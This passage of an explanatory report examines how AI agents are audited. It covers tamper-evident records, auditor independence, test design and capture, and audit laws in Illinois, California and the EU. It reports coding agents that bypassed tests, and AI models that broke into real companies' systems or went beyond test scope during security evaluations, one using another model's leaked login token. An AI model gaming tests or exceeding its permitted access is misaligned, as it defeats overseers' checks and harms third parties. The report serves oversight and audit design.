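Combining the codes of A and B gives 459, and combining those of C and D gives 216. Combining 459 and 216 gives 861, which is called the root. The vendor sends the root to an outside witness as soon as the payments are complete.

Later, an employee changes payment C so that the money appears to have gone to supplier 78 instead of supplier 8. The code for C becomes 146, the combined code for C and D becomes 646, and the root becomes 151. The witness still has the original root, 861, so the auditor knows that somebody changed a record.

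The auditor can check one payment without having all the records. For payment C, it needs the payment itself, the code for D (208), the combined code for A and B (459), and the root from the witness. To check one payment among 3,000, it would need that payment, about 12 codes, and the root.

The made-up function is far too easy to cheat. A payment of 1,193 to supplier 11 also has the code 656, so a forger could substitute it for payment C without changing the root. Real hash functions such as SHA-256 produce much longer codes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same code.

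The witness is essential because an employee who controls the whole database could change a record and then recalculate every code. *aiAuthZ* notes that a complete rewrite can be detected only by comparing it with a code kept outside the database. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that people must still trust the operator if the operator controls the log.

A witness can't detect a record that was false from the start. The vendor could invent a payment approval, calculate its code and send the witness a valid root. Grade 3 addresses this with attested execution. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the computer's owner can't alter, and issue a signed statement identifying the program. The program signs its records with a key that exists only in that area.

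The auditor first checks that the statement matches the published version of the agent. It then checks that the key belongs to the protected area, that the key signed each record, and that the records match the witness's root. If all these checks pass, the vendor could have forged the records only by defeating the hardware's protection. An attested record is evidence only of which program ran and what it recorded, so if the agent misreads an invoice, the record of that mistake will still be authentic.

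### Intact but incomplete records

A record can also be authentic but leave out what matters. Ghanem and Al-Bander give figures from Certisyn, a company that records hashes of the content at 3,413 public web addresses. Certisyn had to exclude 82 of these because its software might have read only part of the content. In 74 cases, the software had stopped at exactly its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. In the other eight, it had cut off a compressed file at the limit.

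If software reads only part of a page, the hash is correct for that part, and signing, witnessing and attesting the hash would not reveal that the rest was missing. In Certisyn's records, 294 of the 298 pages that changed between readings kept exactly the same length, so a check that compared only lengths would have missed nearly all the changes.

Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to come with a declared scope, which states whether the reading finished, which set of items the record came from, and what was excluded and why. Suppose the vendor's export tool stops after 2,000 of the month's 3,000 invoices. With a declared scope, the auditor would know that 1,000 were missing. Without one, the auditor is allowed to draw conclusions only about the 2,000 it saw. The scope does not affect the E grade, because whether a record is complete doesn't determine whether it is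 genuine.

A dishonest company could declare a false scope. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers left out or invented 28 entries in the log that an agent's own software kept. Linking the entries by hashes revealed none of the changes, because an entry that was never written leaves no broken link. A separate log kept outside that software revealed all 28.

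One authentic record can prove that an agent broke a rule. To show that it never did, the auditor needs an independent record in which any violation would appear. For the invoice agent, the bank statement is such a record, because every payment the agent makes appears there.

### The 5.9% result

Ghanem and Al-Bander use their grades to estimate how many faults different audits would find. Their most striking estimate is that an internal audit like the first example, with P = 1, S = 0 and E = 1, would find 5.9% of faults. This figure comes from a model with assumed inputs, not from observed audits.

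The model covers only faults the agent has already missed. The chance that an audit finds and reports one is the chance that the auditor catches it times the chance that the audit team reports it. If the fault would leave no trace in the evidence, this chance is zero.

For the internal audit, they assume that the agent and the auditor each miss 10% of faults, and that 90% of the auditor's misses have a cause that also makes the agent miss the fault. The auditor then catches only 9.9% of the faults that the agent missed. They also assume that an internal team reports 60% of what the auditor catches, so the audit reports 5.9% of the faults that the agent missed (0.6 × 9.9%).

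The result applies to two kinds of fault: a hidden instruction in a supplier's note and a duplicate invoice with altered payee details. For rewritten logs and secret cooperation between the two agents, the model gives zero regardless of the 90% and 60% figures, because it assumes the vendor's logs would show neither fault.

The 5.9% depends heavily on the common-cause share and the reporting rate. Ghanem and Al-Bander report a range of 2.0% to 15.7% when they vary the share between 80% and 95% and the rate between 40% and 80%. Even this range may be too narrow. They assume a common-cause share of 46% for auditors from different vendors, and Kohli found that models from the same family were only slightly more correlated than models from different families. If 46% also applied to the internal audit, the result would be about 31%. An auditor that uses the same model and tools as the agent probably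 shares more misses with it than two different models from one company share with each other, so the true share may lie between 46% and the values they used for the internal audit.

The model also leaves out faults that the human auditors would find themselves. A department that phoned suppliers and compared payments with the bank statement could do much better than 5.9%, so the result is not an estimate of how well internal audits work.

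Comparing audits may be more useful than looking at the individual figures. An outside firm that uses the agent's model family and witnessed records finds 8.9% of the faults it is worst at finding, while an internal team with different components and attested records finds 51.6%. If the assumptions are roughly right, a company with a limited budget may gain more from changing the auditor's tools than from hiring an outsider who uses the same ones.

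This comparison also shows a problem with using the lowest grade as the overall grade. The internal team has P = 1, S = 3 and E = 3, so its overall grade is 1. An audit with 2 on all three scales has a higher overall grade but finds only 45.8% of the faults it is worst at finding. A step from 1 to 2 on one scale may not matter as much as the same step on another. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge this and require auditors to publish all three grades, with the lowest only as a summary.

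An auditor could also reach a perfect detection rate in the model by flagging every invoice, because the model does not count false alarms. When an auditor's performance is known, Ghanem and Al-Bander want the report to include the false-alarm rate.

Planting faults in test agents and having auditors with different S grades look for them would replace these assumptions with measurements. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose such a study, with panels of at least three auditors on shared components to distinguish common causes from faults that are merely hard to find. A large manufacturer could run a small version with its own invoices to learn how often its auditor and its agent miss the same faults, which it can't learn from a list of their components.

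## One verification system for three users

Like the manufacturer, the vendor and the auditor could use test invoices with planted faults, the vendor to improve the agent and the auditor to compare it with other agents. The three might therefore share one verification system, though each needs something different from it. Such a system consists of the tests, records, thresholds and decision rules used to decide whether an agent is fit for use.

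The vendor's engineers need reproducible failures, and they need them within a day or so. If the agent makes a double payment, they want the two invoices that caused it, in the order the agent received them. A report that the agent is 96% accurate doesn't help them much.

The manufacturer needs evidence about its own use of the agent, with its suppliers, bank connection and clerks. It also needs a warning when the model, the tools or the vendor's settings change.

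The auditor needs tests that cover every kind of failure listed in its standard, records that nobody has altered, and results it can compare between vendors and from year to year.

Some of these needs conflict. Telling the vendor more about a failed test makes its next result on that test less meaningful. Matching the tests more closely to one manufacturer's invoices makes it harder to compare the agent with one that another company uses. The auditor can deal with this second conflict by running a common set of tests for every customer and a smaller set tailored to each. The first conflict depends on who gets to see the tests.

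### Who decides what

Sharing a system doesn't require giving one party control of it. Running it involves at least eight decisions, which different people can make.

| Decision | Who makes it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the tests | The vendor writes the visible tests, the auditor writes the withheld ones, and the manufacturer adds cases from its own invoices | Each knows about failures that the others might not think of |
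| Who sees them | Everyone sees the visible tests, but only the auditor sees a withheld test before retiring it | The vendor can't fit the agent to tests it hasn't seen |
| Who runs them | The vendor runs the visible tests, the auditor runs the withheld tests on its own machines, and the manufacturer runs a trial in its own systems | The vendor gets quick results but can't record the withheld tests |
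| Who holds the records | An outside record keeper, with copies of the results for all three | Nobody can quietly change the record of their own conduct |
| Who sets the pass mark | The manufacturer, before it sees any results, and no lower than a published minimum | The manufacturer bears much of the loss, but outsiders bear some of it |
| Who grants exceptions | The manufacturer's risk department, in writing and with an end date | The accounts department wants the agent, so it would be approving its own request |
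| Who pays | The vendor and its customers, through a fund with fixed fees | The auditor's income doesn't depend on its verdict |
| Who publishes | The auditor, in a fixed format, with narrow redactions | The vendor would prefer to publish only good results |

The pass mark is probably the hardest of these to assign. The vendor has a reason to set it low. The auditor doesn't pay for delays and could be blamed for an accident, so it may set the mark too high. The manufacturer has a stake in both speed and safety, but it may ignore harm to unpaid suppliers and other outsiders, who bore 30% of the loss in the earlier worked example. An industry body or a regulator could set a minimum pass mark to protect these outsiders.

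A smaller problem with fixed fees is that, if reruns are free, the vendor may use the auditor for free testing and submit versions it has barely checked. The vendor should therefore pay for extra reruns, at the same price whether the agent passes or fails.

If teams in one company fill all three roles, the chief executive can overrule any of these assignments. The company can still store the records outside the company and have the auditor report to the board. The chief executive could still ignore a bad result, but it would be harder to hide.

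### One release of the invoice agent

Suppose the vendor submits version 4 of the invoice agent in March. The auditor receives a copy, and the record keeper receives a code that identifies the exact version, so nobody can later substitute another. The manufacturer sets a pass mark of 98%, with no payments to unapproved bank accounts. It then runs the agent alongside its clerks for two weeks without letting it pay anyone, while the auditor runs 500 withheld tests.

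In one test, a supplier splits a bill into two invoices and sends the first one twice, and the agent pays it both times. Following Sion and April's principles, the auditor tells the vendor which invoices were sent, in what order, what the agent did and which requirement it broke, but doesn't share the test's code or a fix. The manufacturer learns which requirement the agent failed and postpones the release. The record keeper stores the complete test and its result.

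The vendor repairs the fault and submits version 5. The auditor reruns all 500 tests, since a repair can break something that used to work. Sion and April also limit the number of repair rounds. If the agent still pays split bills twice after the last round, the auditor reports the requirement as violated, and the manufacturer decides whether it can use the agent for everything except split bills.

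Version 5 handles split bills correctly, but it pays an invoice for 1,030 against an order for 1,000. The auditor counts this as a failure. The vendor disputes the result, arguing that the manufacturer accepts price differences of up to 5%.

The test may be wrong here, not the agent. The auditor asks the manufacturer's purchasing manager for the written policy and checks its date. If the 5% rule existed before the test, the auditor corrects the test, rescores every version it affected and sends the correction to everyone who received the original result. If the manufacturer has only just decided to accept such differences, the failure stands and the new rule applies from the next version, because otherwise the manufacturer could turn any failure into a pass by changing its policy afterwards.

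The vendor and the auditor might also disagree about what the agent did, in which case a person can repeat the check by hand. Ghanem and Al-Bander treat a human checker as sharing no technical components with the agent, though both may find the same invoices difficult. If the vendor and the auditor still disagree, a second auditor whom both named in advance can decide. Until then, the report should mark the result as disputed.

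The manufacturer starts using version 5 in April. In July, the supplier of the underlying model replaces that model. The vendor gives notice before the switch, and the record keeper marks the April results as belonging to the old version. The manufacturer lowers the agent's hourly payment cap until new results arrive.

The auditor repeats the 500 tests to compare the two versions, and adds 200 new ones. On the repeated tests, the old version failed eight and the new one fails six, so the overall score has risen from 98.4% to 98.8%. Anyone who saw only the score would have welcomed the update, but four of the six failures involve credit notes, which the new version treats as bills and the old one handled correctly. The vendor receives an example of the new fault. The manufacturer is warned and sends credit notes to a clerk, and the vendor's other customers receive the same warning.

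### Replacing withheld tests

Each example the vendor receives uses up a withheld test. If the auditor starts with 1,000 withheld tests and reveals 20 each round, it will have revealed 200 after ten rounds, a fifth of the pool. If a new test costs 150 to write and check, replacing those 200 costs 30,000.

Replacing them isn't enough to keep the score accurate. Suppose the agent passes 750 of the 1,000 tests at first, and the vendor's fixes work only for the exact invoices it has seen. After ten rounds, the agent passes 950 tests, which raises its score from 75% to 95%, but it still handles only 75% of new invoices correctly.

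The auditor could drop the 200 revealed tests, but the agent would then pass 750 of the remaining 800, or about 94%, because the auditor reveals only failures and most of the remaining tests are ones the agent passed from the start. The agent would still score 90% if the auditor replaced the revealed tests with new ones after each round.

A fix usually helps with similar invoices too, so some of the improvement would be real. To measure how much, the auditor needs a separate pool of tests used only for scoring. The vendor gets examples from the first pool but only a total score from the second. For the final decision, the auditor should use tests that it has never run on any version of the agent.

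A vendor can also pass by luck if it tries often enough. With 200 new tests and a pass mark of 97%, an agent that is right 95% of the time has about a 12% chance of passing. With ten attempts, each on new tests, it has about a 73% chance of passing at least once. The auditor should therefore limit the number of attempts and publish how many the vendor used.

### How each role could capture the system

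Capture occurs when a checker serves the interests of those it is meant to check. The vendor, the manufacturer and the auditor could each cause it without breaking an obvious rule.

The vendor can fit the agent to the withheld tests without seeing them, by guessing their contents from the examples it receives or by hiring the person who wrote them. The agent may also fit itself to the tests without anyone intending it. Sion and April cite research in which coding agents often changed or bypassed tests that conflicted with the specification. The auditor should therefore choose the final tests only after the vendor has handed over its release version. It should also give the suppliers in the tests realistic payment histories, so that the agent can't easily tell them from real suppliers.

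The manufacturer can narrow the scope of the test. Suppose the pass mark is 98.5% and the agent fails 60 of 3,000 test invoices, scoring 98%. Suppose also that 30 of those failures are among the 300 invoices in foreign currencies. If the manufacturer declares those 300 invoices out of scope, the agent fails only 30 of 2,700, scores 98.9% and passes.

Leaving foreign invoices out of the test may be reasonable if clerks really will handle them. But an agent must not do anything that its test left out. The program that releases payments can enforce this rule by refusing payments in foreign currencies, and the auditor's report should state what the manufacturer excluded and why.

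The manufacturer can also get around a failed test by granting a 30-day exception and renewing it every month. After a year, it has in effect waived the requirement permanently without anyone approving a permanent waiver. Each exception should therefore end automatically, and a second one for the same fault should need the board's approval. The auditor can publish how many exceptions are open and how old they are.

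The auditor may favour cheap checks. Suppose it has 60,000 to spend on testing. Checking whether the agent reads a total correctly costs 5, and staging a fraud with a false supplier, order and delivery costs 600. The auditor can run 12,000 of the first or 100 of the second. Running 12,000 checks looks better in a report, but the staged frauds are more likely to reveal a fault that could cost the manufacturer a lot.

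An auditor that also sells monitoring software has a reason to find faults that its software would fix. It might also get its own test format adopted as the standard, which would make it hard for customers to switch auditors.

To prevent this, the manufacturer's risk department could approve a budget for each type of failure before testing starts, based on how much that failure could cost. The auditor shouldn't sell remedies for faults it reports. A second auditor could rerun a sample of the first auditor's tests and add a few that the first left out.

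### *The AI Evaluability Gap*

The question of who should control the evidence about an AI system also comes up in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, a June 2026 paper by Srivastava and Sah. The gap in the title exists when an organisation has too little evidence to justify a decision about a system. They write the rule for a decision D, such as whether to put an agent into use, as:

Take action D only if Conf(D | E) > τ(D)

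Conf(D | E) is how confident the organisation can be, given the evidence E, that the decision is justified. τ(D) is the confidence the organisation requires. It should set this threshold in advance and make it higher when mistakes would be worse.

This confidence is different from the system's accuracy. Srivastava and Sah imagine two hospitals that use the same diagnostic model, which is 94% accurate at both. One introduced it through a randomised rollout, records when doctors overrule it, and watches for changes in its errors. The other let doctors use it as they liked and has only the accuracy figure. Only the first hospital can justify relying on the model so far, even though the model may work just as well at the second.

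Evidence also goes out of date. As an illustration, Srivastava and Sah let confidence fall exponentially from its starting value:

Conf(t) = Conf₀ × e^(−λt)

Suppose the manufacturer is 95% confident in April that it should use the invoice agent, and it requires 90%. Its confidence falls below 90% after about 5.4 months if λ is 1% a month, or after about a month if λ is 5%. Srivastava and Sah caution that real evidence often loses its value suddenly. The July model update is an example, so the manufacturer can't rely on a fixed schedule of retests.

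They divide the work among producers, verifiers and adjudicators. Producers, such as engineers and product teams, generate logs and test results. Verifiers, such as internal auditors, check that evidence. Adjudicators, such as a board, set the thresholds and resolve conflicts. For the invoice agent, the vendor and the manufacturer's accounts department would be producers, the auditor would be the verifier, and the manufacturer's board would be the adjudicator. The manufacturer would therefore both generate evidence about the agent's use and decide what to do about it.

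Srivastava and Sah reject a central authority over all three because it would create "a single point of epistemic capture". If one body produced the evidence, checked it and set the threshold, anyone who influenced that body could determine what everyone else believed about the agent. They want separate institutions to use common methods, as in financial auditing.

They also separate the decision on whether a system may operate from the decision on whether it is worth its cost. This could help the manufacturer's board, because large savings on clerks then can't make up for weak evidence that the agent is safe.

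The proposal is untested, and Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that it doesn't deal with manipulated evidence. This is a serious omission for a shared system, because a vendor can manipulate evidence by fitting its agent to the tests, and a manufacturer can do so by narrowing the tests' scope. The paper also leaves open how to combine different kinds of evidence, for example when an agent is reliable but treats some suppliers unfairly. Its division of roles is more useful than its formula, at least until somebody shows how to calculate the confidence.

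### One system or several

Srivastava and Sah want common methods, but they could be used in one verification system or several. A single system is cheaper. If the vendor has 20 customers and each commissions its own 1,000 tests at 150 per test, they spend 3 million in total. Sharing one set would cost each of them 7,500. They could also compare their results directly, and they would all learn of a fault that appeared in one customer's test.

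The disadvantage is that the customers would all make the same mistakes. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of missing a particular fault. If the 20 customers share it, either all of them miss the fault or none do. If each has its own system and the misses are independent, the average number who miss the fault is four, the same as with a shared system, but at least one customer almost certainly finds it and can warn the others.

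Having several verification systems helps only if the vendor can't choose between them. If a faulty agent must pass three independent systems that each miss the fault 20% of the time, it has a 0.8% chance of getting through. But if each system also wrongly fails 5% of good agents, requiring all three would block about 14% of them. Real systems wouldn't be fully independent, because test writers tend to overlook the same things, so more than 0.8% of faulty agents would probably get through.

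### The tests run by Irregular

Competing AI companies already share some of their testers. Irregular, an Israeli startup with about 45 employees, tests how well AI models can hack. It usually tells a model to attack a target in an isolated environment, scores the attempt and recommends safeguards, according to The Indian Express's *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems during Irregular's tests.

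Meta's model Muse Spark exploited a weakness in another company's systems. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that had accidentally given the model internet access. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May. It guessed a password in one case and found login details in public records in the other two, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Google said Gemini stopped itself each time before doing further damage.

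Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to one scenario, in which a model had to help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular's engineers had made up the company's name without realising that it matched a real website's address. Most runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful the models attacked the real site, because someone had left internet access on and the models treated the site as part of the test.

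One setup error at a shared tester affected several competitors, much as a shared component can make two auditors miss the same fault. The shared tester also helped spread the warning. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and found three break-ins connected with Irregular's environment. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, the day before Anthropic announced its findings (OpenAI, 2026), and says it told all the affected companies in late July. If each company had used its own tester, the error might have affected only one of them, but the others would have had less reason to look for similar errors.

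The break-ins were rare, which made them hard to find. Irregular says they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a series of 5,000 runs would have about a 39% chance of at least one break-in. A reviewer who read a random 1% of the logs would have a 1% chance of seeing any particular break-in. It would be much easier to send an alert whenever a model in a supposedly offline test connected to the internet.

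Before a test begins, someone other than the tester should also check that the test environment is isolated. The AI company's staff could do this by trying to open an outside website from inside it. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it and outside testers agree on isolation, monitoring and stop conditions.

In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward objects that an outside reader could not check any of the claims in Irregular's account. The account doesn't give the number of incidents, and it treats several break-ins as one because they had the same cause. Irregular wrote that it had waited until all the relevant customers had commented publicly, but Google confirmed its case only in September, after a newspaper report. Google said it hadn't needed to announce the incident because its safety checks had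 worked.

In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of tests, which can involve thousands of runs. If the AI companies set these deadlines to release models sooner, their hurry affects the quality of the outside tests as well as their own.

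The case also shows how much customers can lose when a shared tester changes its methods. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular has cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a better way to contain them. This is a sensible precaution, but Irregular considers controlled internet access essential for some realistic tests, so several leading AI companies may have lost those tests at the same time.

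They could turn to another evaluator, but its system may have similar weaknesses. In late July, UK AISI was running its own hacking tests and had deliberately given the models internet access. According to OpenAI, models from two companies went beyond the scope of those tests in 19 incidents. UK AISI noticed within about three days and contained the activity roughly an hour later. In one incident, an OpenAI model used a login token that another company's model had left on a public website. An evaluator that tests several companies' models at once therefore has to keep them apart, or one model can affect another's results.

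### Shared records and separate judgments

A middle course is for the vendor, its customers and several auditors to use the same version codes, failure reports and incident reports, while each auditor writes its own withheld tests and reaches its own verdict. A customer could then learn that one auditor had passed the invoice agent and another had failed it, and ask why.

Requiring evaluators to report every break-in to a common register within a few days would keep much of the benefit of a single system. With such a rule, other evaluators could have checked their own environments for Irregular's mistake in July without waiting for four companies to decide separately what to announce. Irregular has promised a paper on safe testing, which could spread the general lessons, but The Record notes that it gave no publication date.

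Sharing records also creates risks. Other vendors can learn what an auditor tests for from an example of a double payment, and a fraudster may learn how to exploit the agent. The register could list the type of fault immediately and add the example only after the vendor had fixed the fault and the auditor had retired the test.

The record keeper could also become a single point of failure. If its software dropped every invoice after the tenth page, all the auditors would miss the same charges. Each auditor should therefore gather some evidence directly, for instance by getting statements from the bank.

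A software company might instead sell the manufacturer one package to build, run and audit its agents. A single contract and logs that already worked together would appeal to a firm with few staff. But the audit tool would probably read invoices through the same software as the agent. The supplier would also have little reason to make the tool good at finding faults in the rest of the package.

Irregular doesn't sell such a package, but it said in a 2025 press release that, besides testing, it helps to define security frameworks for deploying models safely. Google's Heather Adkins called it "our training partner", according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, though it isn't clear from this whether Irregular helps to train Gemini. A tester that also advises on safeguards may hesitate to report that its advice failed. There is no public evidence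 that Irregular has hesitated in this way.

A manufacturer that wants the package can still use the package's audit tool for everyday checks. The contract should let the manufacturer export the complete records, give an outside auditor access to the agent, and cancel the audit tool while keeping the rest of the package. If a trial with planted faults shows that most of the faulty invoices the tool misses are ones the agent also pays, the manufacturer needs an auditor with different tools.

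## Laws and proposals that require independent audits

The manufacturer can write an auditor's access into its contract only if the vendor agrees, and an AI company that gives evaluators access can also withdraw it. A law can remove that choice by requiring a company to have an audit and giving the auditor a right to see documents. It can also protect employees who answer the auditor's questions, bar auditors with conflicts of interest, and punish those who sign false reports. Illinois and California both passed laws on AI audits in 2026, but neither state's laws do all of this.

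### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, these companies must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the Act's safety rules.

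The company chooses and pays the auditor. Under the Act, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. The company therefore can't pay a bonus for a favorable report, but it can still replace the auditor the next year after an unfavorable one. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a business partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic would count.

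The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents the company publishes under the Act. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can forbid notes and copies. These limits protect trade secrets, but they would make it hard for a second auditor to check the first one's work.

The company also writes much of the standard it is audited against. It has to publish a safety framework covering ten topics, such as how it decides that a model is dangerous and how it manages risks from using its models internally. The auditor checks whether the company follows this framework, but the Act doesn't say how strict the framework must be. If the invoice vendor were under a similar law, it could promise to test for duplicate payments without promising any particular result. An honest auditor would then confirm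 that the vendor had kept its promise, even if the agent failed half the tests.

Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also describe and justify its redactions as far as secrecy allows. This is better for readers than the terms of OpenAI's monitoring pilot, under which the evaluators could not disclose redactions on their own. But the state may also receive only a redacted report, so officials may be unable to tell whether the company removed too much.

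The Act protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company. It does not include the auditor among these recipients. An engineer who told the attorney general that a monitoring program had been off for a week might therefore have protection that she would lack if she told only the auditor. Illinois's general whistleblower law still applies and may fill part of this gap. The dispute over Korbak's conversations with METR suggests that the gap matters.

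The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Violations include failing to have the audit, making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and breaking the company's own framework. The maximum first fine is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the Act covers. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report, though other laws might.

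### California's rules for auditors

California regulates auditors but does not require anyone to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on the subject in September 2026, CIO Dive reports.

The first, whose text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. This means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. The rules on conflicts of interest are more detailed than Illinois's:

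- An auditor can't have a financial, business or employment relationship with the company that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Ordinary audit fees are allowed.
- It can't audit anything that it materially designed, built or operated for the company.
- It can't assign someone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months.
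- Its staff can't seek or accept a job with the company while they are working on the audit.

Under the second rule, a tester like Irregular, which also advises on security, couldn't carry out a covered audit of any safeguards it had designed for a client. The last rule lets an auditor accept a job the day after the audit ends, whereas an earlier version of the bill would have made auditors wait 12 months.

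The auditor gives its report to the audited company, and the law doesn't require either of them to publish it. The report must list anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess, and any important gaps in the auditor's access or evidence. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the state, which can remove the auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general. The auditor's employees have protection if they report misconduct, but the law adds none for employees of the audited company. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's existing rules on independence instead.

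The other law lets the state designate some auditors as "independent verification organisations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The version in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria. Companies can choose whether to use a designated verifier, and may pay it market rates as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. Each verifier must report every year on its methods and on any funding changes that affect its independence.

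Illinois requires audits but sets few rules on who may do them. California sets many rules for auditors, though it doesn't require audits, and its register seems to cover only audits connected with California law. A firm that California had removed from the register could perhaps still audit the same developer for Illinois.

### The EU code and the White House Accord

Model providers can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Koivula and Tlaie note that the code sets out when independent assessments are required. Signatories that provide the most capable models agree to have qualified outside evaluators test them, with two main exceptions. One is for a model at least as safe as a comparable model whose risks are already well understood. The other is for a provider that searched early and still found no qualified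 evaluator, though that provider must account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

The second exception is reasonable, since even METR struggles to hire enough researchers. But the provider runs the search and helps decide who is qualified, so it could perhaps avoid an outside test by setting its requirements too high.

The White House Accord of September 2026 is shorter and vaguer. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers: each company agrees to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and have independent board members oversee the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method.

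The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, The Western Journal, 2026). A federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027, and its report may show whether the government agrees.

| Instrument | Whom it covers | Who chooses and pays the auditor | What the public sees | Companies that only deploy agents |
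|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of the most advanced models | The developer | A summary and a redacted report | Not covered |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors who check compliance with state law | Left open, but the audited company may pay | The register, but not the audit reports | No duty to have an audit |
| California SB 813 | Auditors who want state designation | The assessed company may choose and pay | The criteria for designation, but not the assessments | Can volunteer |
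| EU code | Signatories, with outside evaluation for the most capable models | The provider chooses; the code names no separate payer | Summaries, where these help to assess or reduce serious risks | Not covered, though the AI Act gives some deployers other duties |
| White House Accord | Six technology companies | Each company chooses; payment is left open | No public report promised | Not covered |

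None of these laws or proposals requires an audit of the manufacturer that uses the invoice agent. They don't require one of the vendor either, unless it trains one of the largest models itself. An Illinois audit might cover the company that trained the underlying model, but it wouldn't reveal that the manufacturer had let the agent edit bank details. The manufacturer could still use SB 813 by requiring in its contract that a designated verifier assess the agent.

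### California's suit against OpenAI

Officials can also take action after harm occurs, even without a law on audits. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. He alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

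The suit claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke the state's law against unfair competition, partly by making deceptive promises about safety. Attorney General Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The California Attorney General's Office argues in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. No court has yet tested these allegations.

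OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published a technical report and a separate independent one since the attack, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. He also said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to.

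Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also broke into real systems during tests, so OpenAI is right that the problem is wider, but this doesn't show whether OpenAI's own promises were accurate. The independent report may help OpenAI's defence, though a court might give it less weight because OpenAI limited the report's scope and could redact it.

The two sides also disagree about access. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month. He alleges in his complaint that OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). If that is true, even an official with legal powers can struggle to get records within two months. An auditor with a yearly deadline would need a faster way to enforce its rights. The Illinois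 Act has no separate penalty for refusing access, although a refusal might count as failing to have the required audit.

The suit could also make it riskier for companies to break voluntary promises. A company that signed the Accord and then skipped the outside audit would not violate any audit law, but it might face a similar claim that it had deceived the public.

### Licensed private verifiers

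SB 813 grew out of a more ambitious idea. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a version of it in 2023. Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, has since promoted another version and sponsored SB 813.

As Scholl describes Fathom's version, the government sets standards for the outcomes it wants and licenses private verifiers to check whether AI developers meet them. Developers that choose to take part must obtain a certificate from a verifier and in return receive some protection from lawsuits. A verifier that fails to uphold the government's standards can lose its licence. Hadfield and Clark would also let verifiers impose real penalties on developers, so that they could punish one without dropping it as a client.

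The protection from lawsuits shrank as SB 813 went through the legislature. An early version let developers use a certificate as a defence against liability if their system was certified when it injured someone. A later version only required the court to presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

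In the earlier worked example, the vendor would spend 2 million on tests if it had to compensate outsiders in full. If a certificate instead protected it from paying for any of the harm, and a lenient verifier sold one for 0.3 million without requiring the tests, the vendor would buy the certificate and ship the faulty agent. Strong protection from liability can therefore make an agent less safe, unless the government can keep lenient verifiers out of the market.

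Scholl argues that verifiers would do the minimum the government required and compete on speed and low cost, because developers would leave a verifier that did more. Customers usually want strict checks on what they buy, such as fire safety checks on a building, but some buyers of AI might prefer a product checked by a lenient verifier because it has more features, particularly if other people would bear much of the harm.

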